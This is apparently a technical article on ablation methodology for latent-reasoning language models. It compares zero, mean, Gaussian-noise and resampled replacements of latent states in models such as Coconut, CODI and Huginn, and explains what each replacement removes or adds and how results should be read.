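The global mean $\mu$ is the same for all steps and problems. The difference $\mu_t - \mu$ depends only on the step, while the remainder $r_t(x)$ also depends on the problem and averages to zero over the reference set. At a given step, only the remainder can distinguish one problem from another. If it makes up 20% of the squared length of a typical state, most of what zeroing removes is the same for every problem at that step, so it could not have carried an intermediate result.

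Li and colleagues chose zero for their main experiments because it is deterministic, has no noise scale to tune and needs no statistics from the model. Experiments therefore take little compute and are easy to repeat. The researchers also argue that zeroing makes comparisons between models fairer, because the strength of the intervention doesn't depend on the size of each model's hidden states. This argument is weaker, since zeroing moves a state by exactly its own length, so larger states move further. They accept in their limitations section that zeroing may push the model away from its normal states.

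When they replaced the state with zeros, they found flip rates of around 10 to 20% or higher for several models on GSM8K, and mostly below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge. They conclude that arithmetic relies more on the latent steps. This is plausible, but CommonsenseQA's five options also give a disturbed model fewer ways to change its answer than GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

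Replacing the state with zeros is most informative when the model's answers don't change. The replacement removes all three parts of the state and adds a disturbance of its own, so unchanged answers show that the model can manage without the state's original value. If the answers do change, the experiment doesn't show which part was responsible.

### The global mean and the step mean

Replacing a state with a mean keeps some of these parts:

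| Replacement | Common to all steps | Specific to the step | Specific to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |
| Global mean | kept | removed | removed |
| Step mean | kept | kept | removed |

The step-specific part can matter because latent steps may have different roles. When Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's states into words, intermediate results alternated with seemingly meaningless tokens. In a problem about miles walked, the second, fourth and sixth states decoded to 28, the sum of the first two days, while those in between decoded to punctuation. A global mean blends the two kinds of state, so replacing the second state with it removes both the number and any sign that a number belongs there. The step mean removes only the number. If the global mean lowers accuracy and the step mean doesn't, the model probably relies more on a signal about the step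 than on the value stored there.

Supporters of mean replacement prefer it because it preserves whatever is constant across a set of inputs. Miller and colleagues explain that it deletes only the information that varies, and that it stays closer to the model's usual activations than zero does. In a latent slot, the constant part could include a signal that reasoning is still under way, or that the answer should be a number. A researcher who wants to know whether the slot holds anything about the current problem has no reason to remove such signals.

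A mean is still an unusual state, partly because it is too short. Since the remainder averages to zero,

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h_t\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_t\rVert^2 + \mathbb E\,\lVert r_t\rVert^2$$

and the more the states vary between problems, the shorter their mean is compared with a typical state. If the problem-specific part makes up half the squared length, the mean has about 71% of the typical length. The first layer's normalization corrects this before attention reads the vector. But the running vector itself stays short, so whatever the layers add to it counts for more than usual. CODI's projection complicates matters here as well. If the researcher averages the raw states and then projects the average, the final normalization restores its length. An average of states that have already passed through the projection is shorter, and generally points in another direction.

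The mean can also fall where no native state lies. Suppose half of the reference problems need an addition at some step, the other half need a multiplication, and the states for each operation form a separate cluster. The mean then lies between the clusters, and nobody can predict whether the model will process it as an addition, a multiplication or neither.

When states encode numbers, a mean replacement can similarly insert content as well as remove it. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic task, two problems had the intermediate values 7 and 13. If the model arranges values along a line, the average of their states represents 10, which is wrong for both problems. If it arranges them around a circle, which would suit arithmetic modulo 50, the average over many problems lies near the center and may not represent any value.

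Under collapse, by contrast, the remainder is close to zero and the step mean almost equals the native state, so mean ablation changes almost nothing, even if the model would fail without the slot.

### Choosing the reference set

Replacing the state with a mean removes only the information that varies across the reference set. If every reference problem has the intermediate value 12, the mean still encodes 12, so the ablation can't show whether the model needs that value. Li and colleagues compute a separate mean for each model and dataset, so a GSM8K mean preserves whatever all GSM8K problems have in common. Adding commonsense questions to the reference set would remove some of that shared information, and the ablation would then also test whether the model needs it.

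The size of the set matters as well. For $n$ randomly chosen problems, the estimated step mean $\hat\mu_t$ has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \hat\mu_t - \mu_t\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb E\,\lVert r_t\rVert^2$$

A mean taken over one problem is that problem's state, so using it as the replacement amounts to resampling. A mean over seven problems still contains a seventh of the problem-specific variation as a random offset, and a mean over 100 contains a hundredth.

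Miller and colleagues observed an effect of this sort in research on circuits, the sets of model components that carry out a task. They re-examined a GPT-2 circuit that Kevin Wang and others had described in 2023, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test the circuit, Wang's team left it alone and replaced everything else with its mean over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The model kept 87% of its preference for "Mary" over "John". The means came from about seven examples for each sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as the reference set grew. Leftover variation in the small averages is a likely reason. Other changes to the method, such as replacing individual connections instead of whole components, pushed some scores above 100% or below 0%.

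### Lessons from research on circuits

Latent reasoning research adopted zero and mean replacement from this earlier work, where researchers already disagreed about which to use. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) cited a 2023 suggestion that zero should be the gold standard, then compared zero and mean by using each to shrink GPT-2. Starting from the last layer, they replaced one component at a time and removed it permanently if the model's predictions hardly changed.

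On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, the researchers could cut the model by at most 20% using zero replacement before accuracy fell sharply, and the results varied between runs. Using mean replacement, they cut it by 33% and kept 100% accuracy, with only two attention heads left. They suggest that zeroing an irrelevant component can still push later components off-distribution, which makes the zeroed one look important.

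Miller and colleagues treat the choice of replacement as part of the question being asked about a circuit. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections supplies only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, because an activation from another input preserves it. A mean would also preserve it. For the John and Mary example, they recommend zero if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and a mean if the question is only which name.

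This advice also applies to latent states, but one of the arguments for using zeros does not. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that each component adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing that output is the same as removing the component and leaves the rest of the sum in place. But a latent state is the entire input at its position, apart from GPT-2's position embedding. Zeroing it leaves only that embedding, and the position still receives attention.

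### Pause tokens as a control

Unlike the fixed vectors described so far, a pause token is a constant that the model trains with. It is an extra vocabulary entry with a learned embedding, which researchers insert to give the model more positions to compute in. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) explains that pause tokens appear in the model's input, but the training loss does not include predicting them.

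A learned embedding need not resemble zero or a mean. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) examines one that started small and grew about fortyfold. The tokens most similar to this embedding were common ones such as the comma, the period and "the". It was almost perpendicular to the main direction that token embeddings share (cosine similarity 0.05), so it did not resemble a scaled average of them. The model normalizes the embedding before use, so only its direction has any effect, and a zero vector has no direction.

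Coconut has no such constant. Its code defines a special token for latent positions, but *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) explains that this token's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for "<<" and that a hidden state replaces it in every forward pass. The network therefore never receives this embedding as input. A researcher could search for a suitable constant after training, as optimal ablation does, or train a separate model with pause tokens from the start.

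In the original Coconut paper, Hao and colleagues trained separate models, including one that followed Coconut's staged training but used pause tokens instead of latent states. Another followed the same stages with nothing in place of the written steps. Their third benchmark, ProsQA, is the graph task that Aswal and colleagues also used.

| Training | GSM8k (%) | ProntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
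| Question and answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Question and answer only, with pause tokens | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Staged, nothing in the slots | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Staged, with pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

On GSM8k, staged training alone adds 5.1 points to the plain model, constant pause tokens add another 2.5, and feeding back hidden states adds 10.0 more. On the two logic benchmarks, the pause tokens do about as well as the latent states, so nearly all of Coconut's advantage over the plain model there comes from the staged training. (Pause tokens without stages gave very unstable results on ProntoQA, with a reported spread of 21 points.)

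The 10-point gap on GSM8k reflects a difference in depth as well as in the content of the states. The model processes all the pause tokens in a single parallel pass through GPT-2's 12 layers. Coconut needs seven passes for six latent states, so its answer can depend on up to 84 layers in sequence. This control therefore cannot separate the effect of the extra depth from that of the information passed from step to step.

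Because the pause-token model has its own weights, the comparison measures what training with latent states adds, not what a trained Coconut model uses. The tie on ProsQA shows that a model can learn the task without feedback, but Coconut may still have learned to use its states. On GSM8k, a trained model may lose much more than 10 points without its latent slots, because its weights have adapted to having them.

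Aswal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on arithmetic. Their pause-token model scored 26.4%, 9.3 points below Coconut. Removing the latent states from the trained Coconut, as described earlier, lowered its score by 28 points, about three times that gap. Removing the pause tokens from the pause-token model lowered its score by only 5 points.

Training can also reverse the result. Aswal and colleagues trained another Coconut model in which 30% of the examples came from other stages of the curriculum. It scored 30.8% with its latent states and 39.1% without them, close to the 41.9% of a model trained only on written reasoning. The earliest stage uses ordinary written reasoning, so this model may have gone back to writing out its steps when the latent slots were missing.

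## Replacing or disturbing the state with Gaussian noise

A zero or mean vector is the same for every problem, so a surprising result may come from that particular vector. Gaussian noise gives a new replacement on every draw, and researchers can adjust its strength. But "noise" can mean several operations, and adding noise to the state instead of replacing it may leave most of the original information in place.

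The practice goes back to causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. They then restored hidden states from the clean run to see which ones brought the answer back. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared this method with swapping in a different subject. The two methods sometimes pointed to different parts of the model, and Zhang and Nanda recommended the swap because noise can push a model off-distribution.

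In causal tracing, researchers use noise to damage a run, then measure the effect of restoring particular states. In an ablation that overwrites a latent state with noise, they measure the damage itself, so side effects of the noise count directly toward the effect size.

### What each kind of noise removes

| Operation | The problem's own content | The average state | Expected squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
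| Noise added to the state | blurred | blurred | $\lVert h_t\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$ |
| Noise around the step mean | removed | blurred | $\lVert \mu_t\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$ |
| Standard noise | removed | removed | $d$ |
| Random direction, native length | removed, except the length | removed | $\lVert h_t\rVert^2$ |
| Noise matched in mean and spread | removed | blurred | $\mathbb E\,\lVert h_t\rVert^2$ |

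Here $d$ is the number of entries in the state. A researcher can also mix the state with noise using $(1-\rho)\,h_t + \rho\,\epsilon$. A small $\rho$ disturbs the state slightly, and $\rho = 1$ replaces it with noise.

How far added noise turns a state away from its original direction depends on their relative lengths. In many dimensions the two are almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between the old and the new state is about

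$$\cos(h_t,\ h_t + \sigma\epsilon) \approx \frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h_t\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2}}$$

A noised state can keep its information even when its cosine with the original is low. Suppose a GPT-2 state has length 27.7 and the researcher adds noise with $\sigma = 1$. The noise is then as long as the state, and the cosine falls to 0.71. But the noise is spread over 768 directions, with a standard deviation of only 1 along each. If the intermediate values 7 and 13 put the state at two points 10 units apart, the midpoint is five standard deviations from each, so a layer that reads this direction can almost always distinguish them. Hiding the difference would take a $\sigma$ of around 10, which makes the noise ten times as long as the state. Noise strong enough to erase a single well-separated value is therefore likely to disrupt everything else too.

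### The length of a noise vector

A vector of $d$ standard normal entries has a length close to $\sqrt d$, which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small ($d = 768$) and 45.3 for Llama 3.2 1B ($d = 2{,}048$). The length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the draws differ almost entirely in direction.

Native states may be similar in length to standard noise, because the normalization described earlier gives every state a length of $\sqrt d$ before its learned scale and shift apply. But if the learned scale is 4 and there is no shift, standard noise is a quarter as long as a native state.

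Measurements on Coconut allow a rough check. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) reports that a problem's six latent states lie about 19 to 20 units from their common center, and that neighboring states have an average cosine similarity of about 0.43. If all six states had the same length $L$ and every pair had the same cosine $c$, their root-mean-square distance $R$ from the center would satisfy

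$$R^2 = \tfrac{5}{6}(1-c)\,L^2$$

which gives a length of about 28. The true value is probably somewhat higher. Coconut uses two states for each reasoning step, and first and second states form separate clusters, so states two positions apart are likely to be more alike than neighbors. If the base model is GPT-2, standard noise is therefore roughly the right length, or a little short.

Each layer normalizes its input, but the running vector keeps its length, as it does with a mean that is too short. When that vector is too long, whatever the layers add to it makes up a smaller share of the result than usual. Suppose the first few layers together add a vector of length 28, perpendicular to the input. The added part makes up half the squared length of the sum if the input also has length 28, but only about 1% if the input is noise of length 280. Later layers read almost pure noise, and the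 position has little chance to rebuild its content from the question. Overlong noise can therefore have a large effect even when the model could easily have done without the original state.

The result thus depends on the noise scale. Li and colleagues use one fixed $\sigma$ for their noise replacements and don't report its value. In a Llama model with 2,048 dimensions, $\sigma = 0.1$ would add a vector of length about 4.5 and $\sigma = 1$ one of about 45, so the two settings would be very different experiments.

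### Why matched noise still misses the real states

Gaussian noise that matches the mean and spread of the native states also has about the same length as them. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* matches its noise in this way to rule out off-distribution inputs. But the noise can still be off-distribution, even when each dimension is matched separately, because this matching doesn't reproduce the correlations between the entries of a real state.

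Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose each entry of the native states has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two entries have a correlation of 0.95:

$$\Sigma_{\text{native}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{noise}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The native states form a narrow band along the diagonal, with variance 1.95 along the band and 0.05 across it. Matched noise has variance 1 in both directions, so on average half of its squared length lies across the band, compared with 2.5% for native states. If the native states are normally distributed, about 60% of the noise vectors fall outside the ellipse that contains 95% of the native states, even though each entry looks ordinary on its own.

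The mismatch can be far larger in a real model. The Coconut analysis above includes an isotropy score, which would be 1 if the states varied equally in all directions. The score was about 0.013. With 768 dimensions, this is the score of states that vary equally along 11 directions and not at all along the other 757. If those 11 directions each involve many entries, matched noise puts only about 1.4% of its variation into them. (The figure would be higher if a few entries accounted for most of the variance, because matching each dimension separately captures that.)

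Coconut's latent states form two clusters, so Gaussian noise matched to their pooled mean and spread also produces samples in the gap between them. Matching the noise to each step separately avoids this problem, unless the states within a single step also form clusters.

Under collapse, noise matched to a single step, like the step mean, hardly differs from the native state, so an unchanged answer shows very little.

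A better match would reproduce the full covariance. With 768 dimensions the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, but the researcher doesn't need to write it out. If $r_t(x_i)$ is the difference between the state for problem $x_i$ and the step mean, the random combination

$$\tilde h_t = \mu_t + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, r_t(x_i)$$

with independent standard normal $\epsilon_i$ has the covariance of the $n$ sampled states. It stays within the directions that those states use. It still blends many problems, so it can land between clusters, and it need not be a reachable state.

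### Scales, draws and controls

Testing a range of noise levels shows how much disturbance the model tolerates, whereas the result at a single level may reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. The Coconut study mixed noise into the latent states on GSM8K, using the formula given earlier, and sampled five answers per problem. Pass@5 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the five. The last column shows the cosine similarity between the original and mixed states, assuming the noise has the same norm as the original state.

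| Noise ratio $\rho$ | Pass@5 (%) | Correct answers out of 5 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 39.20 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 38.67 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 20.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 15.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 12.59 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The drop is steepest between 0.4 and 0.6, where the noise would exceed what remains of the state. Testing only at 0.2 would have suggested that the states hardly matter, while testing only at 1.0 would have suggested that the model needs them for most of the problems it solves. The researchers attribute the model's tolerance of noise at low ratios to the noise falling mostly in dimensions that the model doesn't use, which fits the low isotropy score.

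They also found that at $\rho = 0.2$ the most common of the five answers stayed the same on only 76% of problems, although Pass@5 barely changed. The most common answer would change on some problems even without noise, because the model samples its answers. A second run without noise would show how often this happens.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares how noise affects latent and written reasoning. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed level under weak noise because the model still picked the same tokens, which removed the disturbance at each step. Latent reasoning has no token choice to remove the noise, and accuracy fell as soon as noise was added. It fell faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA, which the paper attributes to arithmetic needing precise states while the graph task tolerates small deviations. But the pause-token comparison showed that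 a model can do almost as well on ProsQA without any feedback, so the slower drop there may only mean that the model depends little on its states.

The same ambiguity affects a programming experiment in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), whose model, NF-CoT, samples latent states from a learned distribution. As $\sigma$ rose from 0 to 3, the cosine with the original states fell to 0.116, so the noise was about 8.6 times as long as the states. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, though the text of the programs changed substantially. The researchers conclude that the latent states influence which solution the model writes, but not whether it succeeds. The model may also be able to solve most of these problems from the question alone.

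Curves for different models are comparable only if the noise is scaled to the size of the states. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) added noise with $\sigma$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to the input embeddings of Coconut and CODI and measured the absolute distance the latent states moved. By this measure, a model with larger states could look less stable even if its states moved by the same proportion.

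Averaging over several noise draws for each problem shows whether the changed answers are concentrated in certain problems. With a single draw per problem, a flip rate of 20% could mean that one problem in five always changes its answer, or that every problem changes its answer on one draw in five. The first pattern means that the model depends on the state for a particular group of problems, while the second means that the noise disrupts all problems about equally.

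Noise can also serve as a control for more specific edits. If removing one direction from a state changes the answer, adding a random change of the same size shows whether any disturbance that large would change it too. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran a similar test on Huginn, a model that passes its state repeatedly through the same layers. They used a linear map to find the directions in the state that make particular words more likely. Huginn kept 17 of 28 correct answers when they removed the direction for a concept in the prompt, and all 28 when they removed the direction for an unrelated word.

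One advantage of this control over a purely random direction is that later layers can respond to the direction for an unrelated word. A random vector of length 5 in 768 dimensions has a component of only about 0.18 along any given direction, so it mostly tests directions that have little effect on the model. But removing the unrelated word's direction may change the state less than removing the concept's, because a state normally has a larger component along a concept it contains. Subtracting vectors of equal length would correct this.

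### Models that start from noise

Huginn needs separate treatment because its own computation begins with noise. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built it with 3.5 billion parameters and three groups of layers. Two layers $P$ encode the text, a core $R$ of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers $C$ produce the token probabilities:

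$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state returns to the same position in the text, whereas Coconut's state moves to the next one. The core also receives the encoded text $e$ at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of iterations $r$ during training, with a mean of 32. They found that runs from different random initial states followed similar paths.

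The starting noise has variance 2/5 in each of 5,280 dimensions, so its length is about 46. Standard Gaussian noise, with variance 1, has a length of about 73, which is too long even for the first iteration. At later iterations, the model's own states carry information about the text, so noise of any length is unlike them.

The core can still process a state replaced with fresh starting noise. It has no input that indicates the current iteration, so if a researcher resets the states at all positions after iteration $k$ of $r$, the rest of the run is the same as a new run with $r - k$ iterations. The researcher can therefore estimate the effect of a reset from the model's performance at different depths. According to *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), Huginn's prediction loss improves by about 1.83 nats (units of log-probability) as the iterations increase from 1 to 32, but by only about 0.001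 between 16 and 32. A reset after iteration 16 of 32 would raise the loss by about 0.001 nats, while a reset after iteration 31 would raise it by about 1.83. The size of the effect depends on how many iterations are left, so it is weak evidence of how much information the state held.

Huginn also recovers from smaller disturbances. When researchers in the same study added noise with 10% of the state's length partway through a run, the disturbance shrank to 0.892 of its size with each iteration, halving in about six. It grew in two ordinary transformers and in the researchers' own recurrent model. Training that recurrent model for another 1,000 steps with varying depth only reduced the growth factor from 1.067 to 1.053, so varying the depth does not seem to explain Huginn's stability. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in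 many looped models each layer of the loop settles at its own fixed point, which would also pull a disturbed state back.

Specific content disappears faster than random noise. When Wang and Reid swapped in another prompt's encoded text partway through Huginn's 16 iterations, the model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few iterations used the new text. The old answer faded within about two iterations. They conclude that the model keeps recomputing its state from the text. They also removed the ten word directions that best described the state. This left 27 of 28 answers intact when done in the second-to-last group of iterations they tested, but none when done in the last group.

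*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared Huginn and two similar designs, which reread the prompt, with looped models that read it only once. Noise with 50 times the norm of the starting state had little effect on the models that reread the prompt. This is less surprising for Huginn, because its starting state is already random and its core rescales its output after every pass.

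Among the models that read the prompt once, the Ouro models still answered normally when the noise had the same norm as the starting state. At twice that norm they misread requests, and at four times they produced broken or unrelated text. Because their starting state is the embedded prompt, the noise damaged the question itself. The experiment therefore shows how much input noise these models tolerate, not how much they rely on intermediate reasoning. Coconut and CODI share features with both groups. Their later positions can still attend to the undamaged question, but they were never trained to start from noise, so their training gave them no comparable incentive to recover from it.

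## States taken at random from other problems

Gaussian noise can match the mean and covariance of the native states and still fall in a region that contains no native states. Resampling avoids this by substituting a state that the model produced on another problem. The replacement is certain to be one the model can reach, but it also carries content from the wrong problem.

### The procedure

To resample the third of six latent states, a researcher takes these steps:

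1. Run the model on the target problem and record its native answer.
2. Pick another problem at random as the donor, run the model on it, and store its third latent state.
3. Run the target problem again and write the stored state over the third latent state.
4. Let the model recompute the later states, decode an answer and compare it with the native one.
5. Repeat with other donors.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) uses the same order of operations, though with matched donors instead of random ones.

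In CODI, the researcher can swap in the donor's state before or after the projection with the same result, because projecting the donor's raw state gives exactly the vector that the donor's own run used as input. With zero and mean replacements, the result can depend on whether the swap comes before or after the projection.

To check the code, a researcher can run a self-swap, which writes the target's own stored state back into its slot and should change nothing. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, swapped Coconut states between math problems, and their self-swaps reproduced the native output token for token. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, ran the same check on three visual latent reasoners, each at two stages of training. Accuracy stayed the same in four of the six cases and differed by one question out of 57 (0.018) in the other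 two.

Researchers often assign donors by shuffling the stored states among the problems. On average, a plain shuffle leaves one problem with its own state, however many problems there are. This hardly matters with 1,000 questions, as in the swaps by Zhang and colleagues, but in a batch of 16 it would mean that 6% of the swaps change nothing. Wei and colleagues shuffle within batches of 16, so they use only orderings that give every problem another problem's states.

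Using several donors for each target shows how much the result depends on the donor. Jin and colleagues used three random pairings for each of 256 questions. With more donors per question, a researcher could also check whether the donors that change the answer share a feature, such as an unusually large number.

### What to swap, and which donors to use

Swapping one state leaves the others in place, and they may hold the same information. A researcher who finds no effect at any single step should therefore also swap the whole sequence. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) swaps one, two, four or all eight states, always at matching positions.

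Wei and colleagues' model, CALR, produces 32 latent states in four blocks of eight. Replacing all 32 just before the answer cut accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, although the model could still read the question. In another test, they replaced only the copy of the earlier blocks that the model reads while producing later ones, and kept the original copy for the answer. Accuracy then fell from 63.8% to 45.4%. This drop measures how much the later blocks depend on the earlier ones, excluding what the earlier blocks contribute directly to the answer.

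When several states are replaced at once, the replacements can all come from one donor problem or each from a different one. *Causal scrubbing*, a guide from Redwood Research to testing explanations of neural networks, describes both as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. Using separate donors tests the stronger claim, because the replacement states may then disagree with one another. If accuracy survives swaps from a single donor but not from separate donors, the model may need a consistent sequence of states, but not one from the current problem.

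The donor state normally comes from the same step as the state it replaces, because a state from another step would also change whatever distinguishes the steps. In CODI, for example, moving a donor's third state into the second slot could remove both the number and the indication that a number belongs there. Even at the same step, the two problems may be at different stages of reasoning. A donor problem that needs only two operations may have its answer by the third state, while a longer target problem is still halfway through.

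The choice of task matters in the same way as the choice of reference set does for mean ablation. States from other GSM8K problems keep whatever all GSM8K problems share, while states from any task also test whether the slot needs to hold something about arithmetic. If swapping in states from the same task has no effect but swapping in states from other tasks does, the model probably uses the states to recognize the kind of problem.

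### Missing information and false information

Resampling keeps the step mean and exchanges only the remainder specific to the problem:

$$\mu_t + r_t(x)\ \longrightarrow\ \mu_t + r_t(x')$$

For this reason, Miller and colleagues group resampling with mean replacement. But a donor state adds its own remainder to the slot, which the step mean does not. Suppose the target's state holds the intermediate value 28 and the donor's holds 15. A wrong answer after the swap could mean that the model lacked the 28 or that it used the 15.

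Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of error "deletion" and "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another. It can also give the model information that contradicts information from other sources, which may produce internal activations unlike any in training.

To separate the two, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. If $L(a)$ is the average loss over all targets when the vector $a$ fills the slot, then

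$$\mathbb E_{x'}\big[L(h_t(x'))\big]\ \ge\ \min_a L(a)$$

because an average over donors cannot be lower than the best single value. Neither a random donor nor a constant contains any information about the target. Li and Janson therefore attribute the entire difference between the two losses to spoofing. On the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2, the best constant caused only 17.7% as much loss as resampling for the median component, so more than four-fifths of the loss from resampling came from false or conflicting information. These components were attention heads and blocks of ordinary network layers. The share could be quite different for latent states.

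*Causal scrubbing*, however, describes a case that Redwood Research counts in favor of resampling. A model normally relies on two modules, M1 and M2. Because its training sometimes switched modules off at random, it has learned to use a third module, M3, when M2 outputs zero. If a researcher replaces M2's output with zero, or with its mean when that is also zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks unimportant. A resampled output doesn't trigger this backup, so the model uses the wrong value and performs much worse, which correctly shows that M2 contributes to its normal answers.

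Li and Janson would classify most of the same damage as spoofing, since the model performs well with a constant in M2's place. The disagreement arises because resampling is better for testing whether the model uses a state when it is present, while the best constant is better for measuring how well the model could do without it. A latent reasoning model may have a similar backup if it can recognize an unusual vector in the slot and recompute the answer from the question.

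Checking whether the new answer matches the donor's can reveal that the model used false information from the donor's state. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) swapped states in LatentChem, a chemistry model with ten latent states. In 600 swaps on tasks that asked for an improved version of a molecule, the model never returned the donor's molecule or the donor's answer.

Guo and colleagues found that visual models gave the donor's answer in 5.3 to 12.7% of cases on four-option questions, and compared this with 25% for random guessing. That baseline is too high. If the donor's answer is a different letter from the correct one, a model that ignores the donor and gets 70% of its questions right will give the donor's letter about 10% of the time, because its errors spread over three wrong options. The observed rates are therefore about what we would expect if nothing transferred.

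Swapping CALR's states may transfer nearly everything from the donor problem. CALR still solved 61.9% of problems when Wei and colleagues hid the question at the answering stage, so its states alone hold almost everything the answer needs. After a swap, the model probably solves the donor's problem. The drop to 1.4% accuracy after swapping cannot confirm this, because deleting the states lowered accuracy to 0.8%. Checking whether the model gives the donor's answer would provide better evidence, especially with donors chosen for their intermediate value, as in Liang and Pan's tests.

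### When a donor happens to agree

A random donor sometimes carries the same relevant content as the target. If a state encodes a feature that takes value $v$ with probability $p_v$, the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{same value}) = \sum_v p_v^2$$

A state taken at random from another problem has a 2% chance of matching the original if it encodes an intermediate value spread evenly over 50 numbers, and a 50% chance if it encodes a balanced yes-or-no feature. Half the swaps therefore leave the yes-or-no feature unchanged, so a flip rate of 50% may mean that the answer depends completely on the state.

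Jin and colleagues compared Coconut models they had trained separately on two versions of GSM8K. In the open version the model had to produce a number, and in the choice version it picked between two options. They replaced all of a question's latent states with those of another question, both early in latent training and at the end.

| Version | Answers changed, early (%) | Answers changed, end (%) |
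|---|---|---|
| Open | 88.67 | 93.23 |
| Choice | 33.33 | 11.33 |

In the choice version, the correct letter is A half the time, so a model that took its letter entirely from the donor would change about half its answers. The early figure is roughly two-thirds of that ceiling, and the final one is less than a quarter. The decline is real, but the gap between the choice and open versions is smaller than it looks. The model solved only about 36% of open problems, so on more than half of them its answer must have changed from a wrong one to another answer. Those changes don't show that the native states were helping.

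An average can also hide effects that cancel across problems. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that the structure of a task can cause such cancellation and keep resampling from exposing a false explanation. Flip rates or answer probabilities for individual problems would reveal the cancelling effects.

### A real state beside the wrong question

In a native run, the model always receives a question together with a state computed from that question. After a swap, it receives the pair $(x, h_t(x'))$, whose state was computed from a different problem. The question and the state each occur in native runs, but they never occur together unless the two problems happen to give the same state. This is similar to the noise example, in which each entry of a vector looked ordinary and only the combination was unusual.

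Suppose the question asks about apples and the replacement state comes from a problem about train speeds. Later positions can attend to both. The model may follow the question and ignore the state, or follow the state and give a wrong number. It may also produce nonsense because it was never trained on conflicts between the two. Such nonsense would be weak evidence of how the model uses the state in a normal run.

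Replacing only the third state can also give a sequence of states that no real problem produces. Swapping the whole sequence from one donor avoids this, because all the latent states then come from a single native run, but they still conflict with the question.

A donor whose question closely resembles the target's would reduce the conflict. But as Li and Janson note, a replacement that depends on the target can carry information about it, so the swap no longer removes everything the state held. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* uses unrelated donors as a control. If they change the answer as often as matched donors do, much of the effect probably comes from general disturbance.

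### How far each replacement moves the state

The distance between a native state and its replacement can be worked out from a few averages. Let the native states at step $t$ have mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The replacement $q$ is independent of the target and has mean $m$ and covariance $S$. We can write the displacement as

$$q - h_t = (m - \mu_t) + (q - m) - (h_t - \mu_t)$$

The last two terms are independent and average to zero, so all the cross terms vanish when we square and take the average:

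$$\mathbb E\,\lVert q - h_t\rVert^2 = \lVert m - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} S + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ is the sum of the entries' variances, which equals the average squared distance of a native state from the mean. Substituting $m$ and $S$ gives the distance for each replacement. The last two columns show the formulas' values for a small example with two equally likely native states, $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$.

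| Replacement | Expected squared distance | In the example | Always a real state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ | 25 | no |
| Step mean | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ | 16 | no |
| Random donor | $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ | 32 | yes |
| Noise with the same mean and covariance | $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ | 32 | no |

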